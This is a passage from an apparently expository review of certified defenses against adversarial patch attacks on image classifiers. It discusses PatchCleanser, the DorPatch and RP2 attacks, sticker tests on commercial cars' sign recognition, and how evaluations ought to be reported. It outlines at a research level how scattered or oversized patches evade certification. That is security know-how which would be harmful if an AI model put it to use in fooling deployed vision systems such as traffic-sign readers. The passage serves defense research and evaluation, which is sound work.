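Guaranteed accuracy can be zero while the model still answers correctly most of the time, so tests outside the budget matter. He, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *DorPatch*, attacking PatchCleanser with patches scattered over the image rather than confined to one region.

He and colleagues first tried RP2, the 2018 attack that puts several stickers on a stop sign. No single mask of reasonable size covers all the stickers, so PatchCleanser's proof doesn't apply. The defense still resisted the attack because its masks hid enough of the stickers to spoil their combined effect.

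DorPatch is built to survive this. The attack first optimizes a map of which pixels to change, then fixes the map and optimizes the pixel values. A penalty gathers the changed pixels into groups, and each group has a minimum area so that someone could print it. Another term spreads the groups out. The attack also optimizes the patch to keep working when a mask hides part of it, using a technique He and colleagues call image dropout.

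The DorPatch paper reports that its attack evades PatchCleanser in both digital and physical tests, and that PatchCleanser can certify the wrong label. This happens when the patch forces the same wrong label under every pair of masks, because the received image then passes the certification check.

The attackers in this experiment had full access to the classifier but no information about the defense's settings. However, DorPatch was clearly designed with defenses that hide parts of the image in mind. The results for RP2 and DorPatch therefore follow the same pattern as Feature Norm Clipping's size test, where patch sizes outside the range that suited the defense did little damage until the attacker also planned for the defense.

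He and colleagues go further and argue that attacks like theirs can in practice evade every certified defense that relies on the patch being confined. They reason that a mask can't grow very large without ruining accuracy on clean images. This is convincing for masking defenses. In a voting defense, a scattered patch can also touch every band, but it must then change enough votes with only the few altered pixels visible in each band. They report evading other certified defenses too, which gives the wider claim some support, but experiments can't establish that it holds for every such defense.

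There seems to be no published test of smaller violations of the assumed limits. A useful test would measure how often PatchCleanser, with masks designed for 32-pixel squares, fails against a square patch 33 or 40 pixels wide, or against a thin strip whose area is within the limit. The closest test is by Chen and colleagues, who tried patches with optimized outlines against PatchGuard and De-randomized Smoothing. Some of those patches may not have fitted inside the squares that the defenses assumed. The optimized outlines raised the error rate by at most 1.4 points over the best fixed shape. Neither defense masks the image, so this result is weak evidence about PatchCleanser.

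An attacker who exceeds the budget leaves every image without a proof, and results within the budget suggest that images without a proof are poorly protected. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* reports an experiment in which the attack got a wrong label past the detection defenses on the vast majority of the images they couldn't certify. The test was demanding, because the attack had thousands of attempts per image and needed only one success. Still, a missing certificate in that experiment usually meant that a successful attack existed.

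### Certificates for images received in use

The certified wrong labels in the DorPatch experiment come from a second assumption, that every input is either a clean image or a clean image with a permitted patch. Zhou and colleagues state it explicitly for MRCert. The assumption applies when a defense issues certificates for incoming images. Such a certificate covers the clean original because one permitted patch could turn the received image back into it.

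If the received image contains a patch larger than the limit, no permitted patch can turn it back into the original. The check can still succeed, and it proves that one more small patch wouldn't change the answer. But that answer may be the one the attacker wanted, and the defender can't tell from the certificate.

A certificate can make an image slightly more likely to be an attacked one. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 100 carry a patch like DorPatch that always makes the system certify the wrong label. Suppose also that the system certifies 62% of the 9,900 clean images. It then certifies 6,138 clean images and 100 attacked ones, so about 1.6% of the certified images carry an attack, compared with 1% of all the images.

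Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the general version of this argument. They write mostly about attacks that change every pixel slightly, where a certificate gives a distance within which the label can't change. This is the distance to the nearest adversarial example only if the starting image is clean and its label is right, though papers often describe it that way. An adversarial image can have a certificate too, and the distance may then be how far it is from the correct label. Even a useless classifier that gives every image the same label can be certified everywhere.

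Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may currently provide more security theater than security, since a defender who trusts them may neglect other precautions. They also think that only the absence of a certificate is reliable and usable information. In PatchCleanser, absence is a warning sign because a permitted patch that changes the label of a certified image always removes its certificate. But once attackers may exceed the budget, absence is no more reliable than presence, since every image without a certificate in the example above is clean.

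They also propose showing certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker can use the certificates to learn where to search for adversarial examples. This would help against outsiders, but not against the attacker in the usual patch threat model, who has the classifier and can run the same checks.

### Limits that follow from real attackers

The choice of budget therefore matters in practice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that the limits on an attacker should follow from a real system and from what people with a reason to attack it can do. They were criticizing the large literature on defenses against tiny changes to every pixel. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could see, and found no compelling example.

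Their best-known case is the stop sign. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss one can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. These attacks take no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also knocks them down.

In a small experiment on handwritten digits, they also tested a defense that nobody had broken within its own limit on how far each pixel could change. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the defended model's accuracy was 0%. Drawing one line across the image at a random angle also worked well. They could do this by querying the model, without knowing its parameters, design or training data, and the median number of queries before an error was six.

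Patch research avoids part of this criticism, since a patch may be as visible as the attacker likes, but the criticism applies more to the limit on patch size. Researchers mostly chose the standard square to make results comparable, as earlier sections describe, and Yang and colleagues call it "unreasonable and impractical" to expect a defender to know the patch size in a real attack. On a road sign 70 centimeters across that fills a 224-pixel frame, a 33-pixel sticker is only about 3 millimeters wider than a 32-pixel one. An attacker willing to put up a 10-centimeter sticker would have little reason to avoid a 10.3-centimeter one.

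However, Gilmer and colleagues argue that a useful threat model has no practical attack or defense that always succeeds. An attacker who may replace the whole sign always succeeds against any system that relies on the picture, so researchers have to set some limit, and it should come from the situation. In one of their scenarios, guards at an entrance don't know everyone's face but make sure that faces are visible. This limits how much of a face a patch could cover, although it would still allow makeup or several small patches. Without the guards there is no such limit, and people can wear brightly patterned clothes without being stopped.

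Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with his co-authors about how to judge a defense. They expect a classifier to be easier to attack if it misclassifies a larger volume of possible inputs. Goodfellow argues that this volume usually doesn't matter, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find and repeat and whether they carry over to other models. He also defends work that assumes artificial limits on attackers as basic research that could help security later.

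Xiang and colleagues present the single square in similar terms, as an open research question that is already very hard because the attacker knows the defense and controls the patch's position and content. This is a fair reason to study it, but it doesn't show that the solution will protect a real system. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the limit on tiny changes also began as an easily measured toy problem. The best solutions to that problem didn't carry over to other attacks.

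PatchCleanser was developed for a simple problem but extends better to harder ones, as long as the defender knows which ones to prepare for. The same proof covers all 1% rectangles, or two separate squares, once the defender supplies suitable masks. Certified accuracy on ImageNet drops by 17 to 18 points in each case, but the method still works.

### What physical attackers managed against commercial cars

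Gilmer and colleagues ask for evidence about real systems, and research on traffic-sign recognition provides some. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They put printed stickers on real stop signs and 25-mph signs and drove past them at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure.

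The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they optimized each patch on a public model and hoped it would also work on the cars. They reproduced three attacks, including RP2, and optimized patches for each on two public models. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limits, which made five pairs of car and sign and 30 combinations of attack, model and pair. They tested each combination three times.

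Twenty-eight combinations never hid the sign. The other two hid a stop sign in all three runs, both on the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks that carried over to an unfamiliar model. One of the two successes was RP2, whose original paper reported a rate of only 18.9%.

RP2 also failed against PatchCleanser, even though its stickers were outside the budget. The comparison is loose, because the systems were different and the car's defenses are unknown, but it suggests that attackers face obstacles besides the patch budget. In these tests, not knowing the model was probably a bigger obstacle than any limit on the stickers. An attacker with inside knowledge might do far better, and the two successes show that even an outsider can sometimes get reliable results.

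Wang and colleagues propose the cars' memory of signs as a further explanation. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for only a second, even when the researchers then hid it for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past its position. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas an attack that makes the car register a fake sign has to succeed only once.

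Suppose the car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance hides it at all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A fake sign that fools the car just 10% of the time at each chance fools it at least once 88% of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with memory included, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

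Memory doesn't explain the pattern in the car tests very well, though. No attack succeeded on the one car that recognized stop signs without remembering them, and both successful attacks were on a car that did remember them.

This kind of memory could make a certified defense's limited budget more useful against a sticker on a real sign and less useful against a fake sign. In an uncropped image, a sticker on a sign looks small from far away and may exceed the budget only when the car is close. If the car recognizes the sign before then, it keeps the sign in memory, and the later frames matter less. This benefit disappears if the system crops the image to the sign, because the sticker then takes up the same share of the crop at any distance. With a fake sign, a single frame that exceeds the budget may be enough for the attacker, because the car keeps the fake sign in memory too. Wang and colleagues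 didn't test a certified defense, so this is an inference from how the memory and certified defenses work.

### Where a limited guarantee still helps

A certificate holds against every attack that stays within the limit it assumes. Defenses without one have usually been beaten by later attacks. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defenses against small changes that three later papers found to be weaker than reported. Chiang and colleagues write that a defender with a proof "need not worry about an adversary with a stronger optimizer".

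*PatchCensor* (2021) notes that a guarantee for the worst patch of a given size also covers natural disturbances of that size. A leaf or a splash of mud on a sign would exceed the limit only by chance, while an attacker can exceed it deliberately. The earlier calculation, which assumes that a fixed share of cases falls within the limit, is therefore more realistic for dirt than for a determined attacker.

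It is harder to say whether a certificate forces attackers to use something more conspicuous. For a single patch it does force a larger or differently shaped one, but 3 millimeters isn't conspicuous. DorPatch had to be more elaborate than RP2 to escape the budget, and it took more skill and computing. But it limits how far the pixels change and places the changes in busy parts of the picture, and He and colleagues describe the digital version as nearly invisible.

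The guarantee also has to justify any accuracy the defense loses on unattacked inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a way to calculate how often attacks must occur before a defense improves overall accuracy. In their example, a defense called ALP is more accurate overall than an undefended model only if at least 7.1% of inputs carry an attack of the assumed kind.

The same calculation works for PatchCleanser. Its best ImageNet network has a clean accuracy of 84.8% without the defense and 83.9% with it. Let q be the share of images that carry an attack and s the share of those attacks that stay within the budget. Assume that every attack fools the undefended network, and that the defended one gets only the guaranteed cases right. The defense then improves overall accuracy if

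62.1 × s × q > 0.9 × (1 − q).

If all attacks are within the budget, the guarantee makes up for the lost accuracy once 1.4% of images carry an attack. The threshold rises to 2.0% if 70% of attacks are within the budget and 12.7% if only 10% are. If none are, the guarantee never makes up for the lost accuracy. The calculation leaves out the computation needed to run the classifier at least 36 times per image. It also treats all errors as equally serious, though the defense may be justified at much lower attack rates when an error could mean a missed stop sign.

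### What an informative evaluation would report

A report that followed the advice of Gilmer and colleagues would start by specifying a system and an attacker. For a road-sign classifier, it would state the largest sticker the designers want to withstand, the shortest distance at which the classification matters, and whether the system crops the image. These choices determine the pixel limit.

The next item is accuracy over a range of patch sizes, with a clear statement of which settings stay fixed. PatchCleanser's published curve uses new masks for each size, so each point describes a differently configured system. A single system with masks for 32-pixel squares has a certified accuracy of 62.1% for squares up to that size, and no certificate for larger squares that may appear anywhere in the image. Both curves are useful, but a buyer who installs one configuration needs the curve for a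 fixed configuration. A voting defense can certify several sizes with the same settings.

*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* trains its network for certified accuracy averaged over a uniform distribution of patch sizes. This kind of average could summarize certified accuracy across patch sizes in one number. It would suit natural damage better than attacks, because an attacker can choose the size that works best.

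The report should give the share of images that pass for every permitted shape, since the attacker can pick the worst one. PatchCleanser's test with all 1% rectangles does this. If the attacker can also choose between kinds of attack, the report should give the share that pass for every kind. PatchCleanser certifies 49.8% of 500 ImageNet images against any 1% rectangle and 45.8% against two 1% squares. Even if both tests used the same 500 images, the share that passes both could be anything from zero to 45.8%. Results for several patches should also compare equal total areas, as Xiang and colleagues do, to separate the effect of number from that of area.

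PatchCleanser's evaluation covers different patch sizes, pairs of patches and all 1% rectangles, but it includes no attacks. Xiang and colleagues explain that they don't need any, because certified accuracy is already a lower bound on accuracy under every permitted attack. That is correct within the budget, but there is no lower bound for attacks that exceed it, and only running such attacks can show how quickly accuracy falls.

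Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers would keep the masks for a 32-pixel square and attack with patches of 33, 40, 48 and 65 pixels, placed where possible so that no mask covers them completely. They would optimize each patch against all the masked copies at once to get the same wrong label from every copy. If that failed, they could aim for a wrong majority and try to make every mask that gives the correct label fail the second round. They would need to test thin strips and pairs of small patches in the same way. They would then report the accuracy on images certified at 32 pixels and the share of wrong answers that received a certificate.

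Gilmer and colleagues describe a check that would help catch weak attacks in these tests. They call it hardness inversion when a defense seems to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker. An attacker allowed a 40-pixel patch can leave the outer pixels unchanged and use a 33-pixel one, so accuracy under the best attack can't rise with the size limit. If the measured accuracy does rise on the same images, the search for a larger patch probably got stuck, and the researchers should improve the attack before drawing conclusions about the defense.
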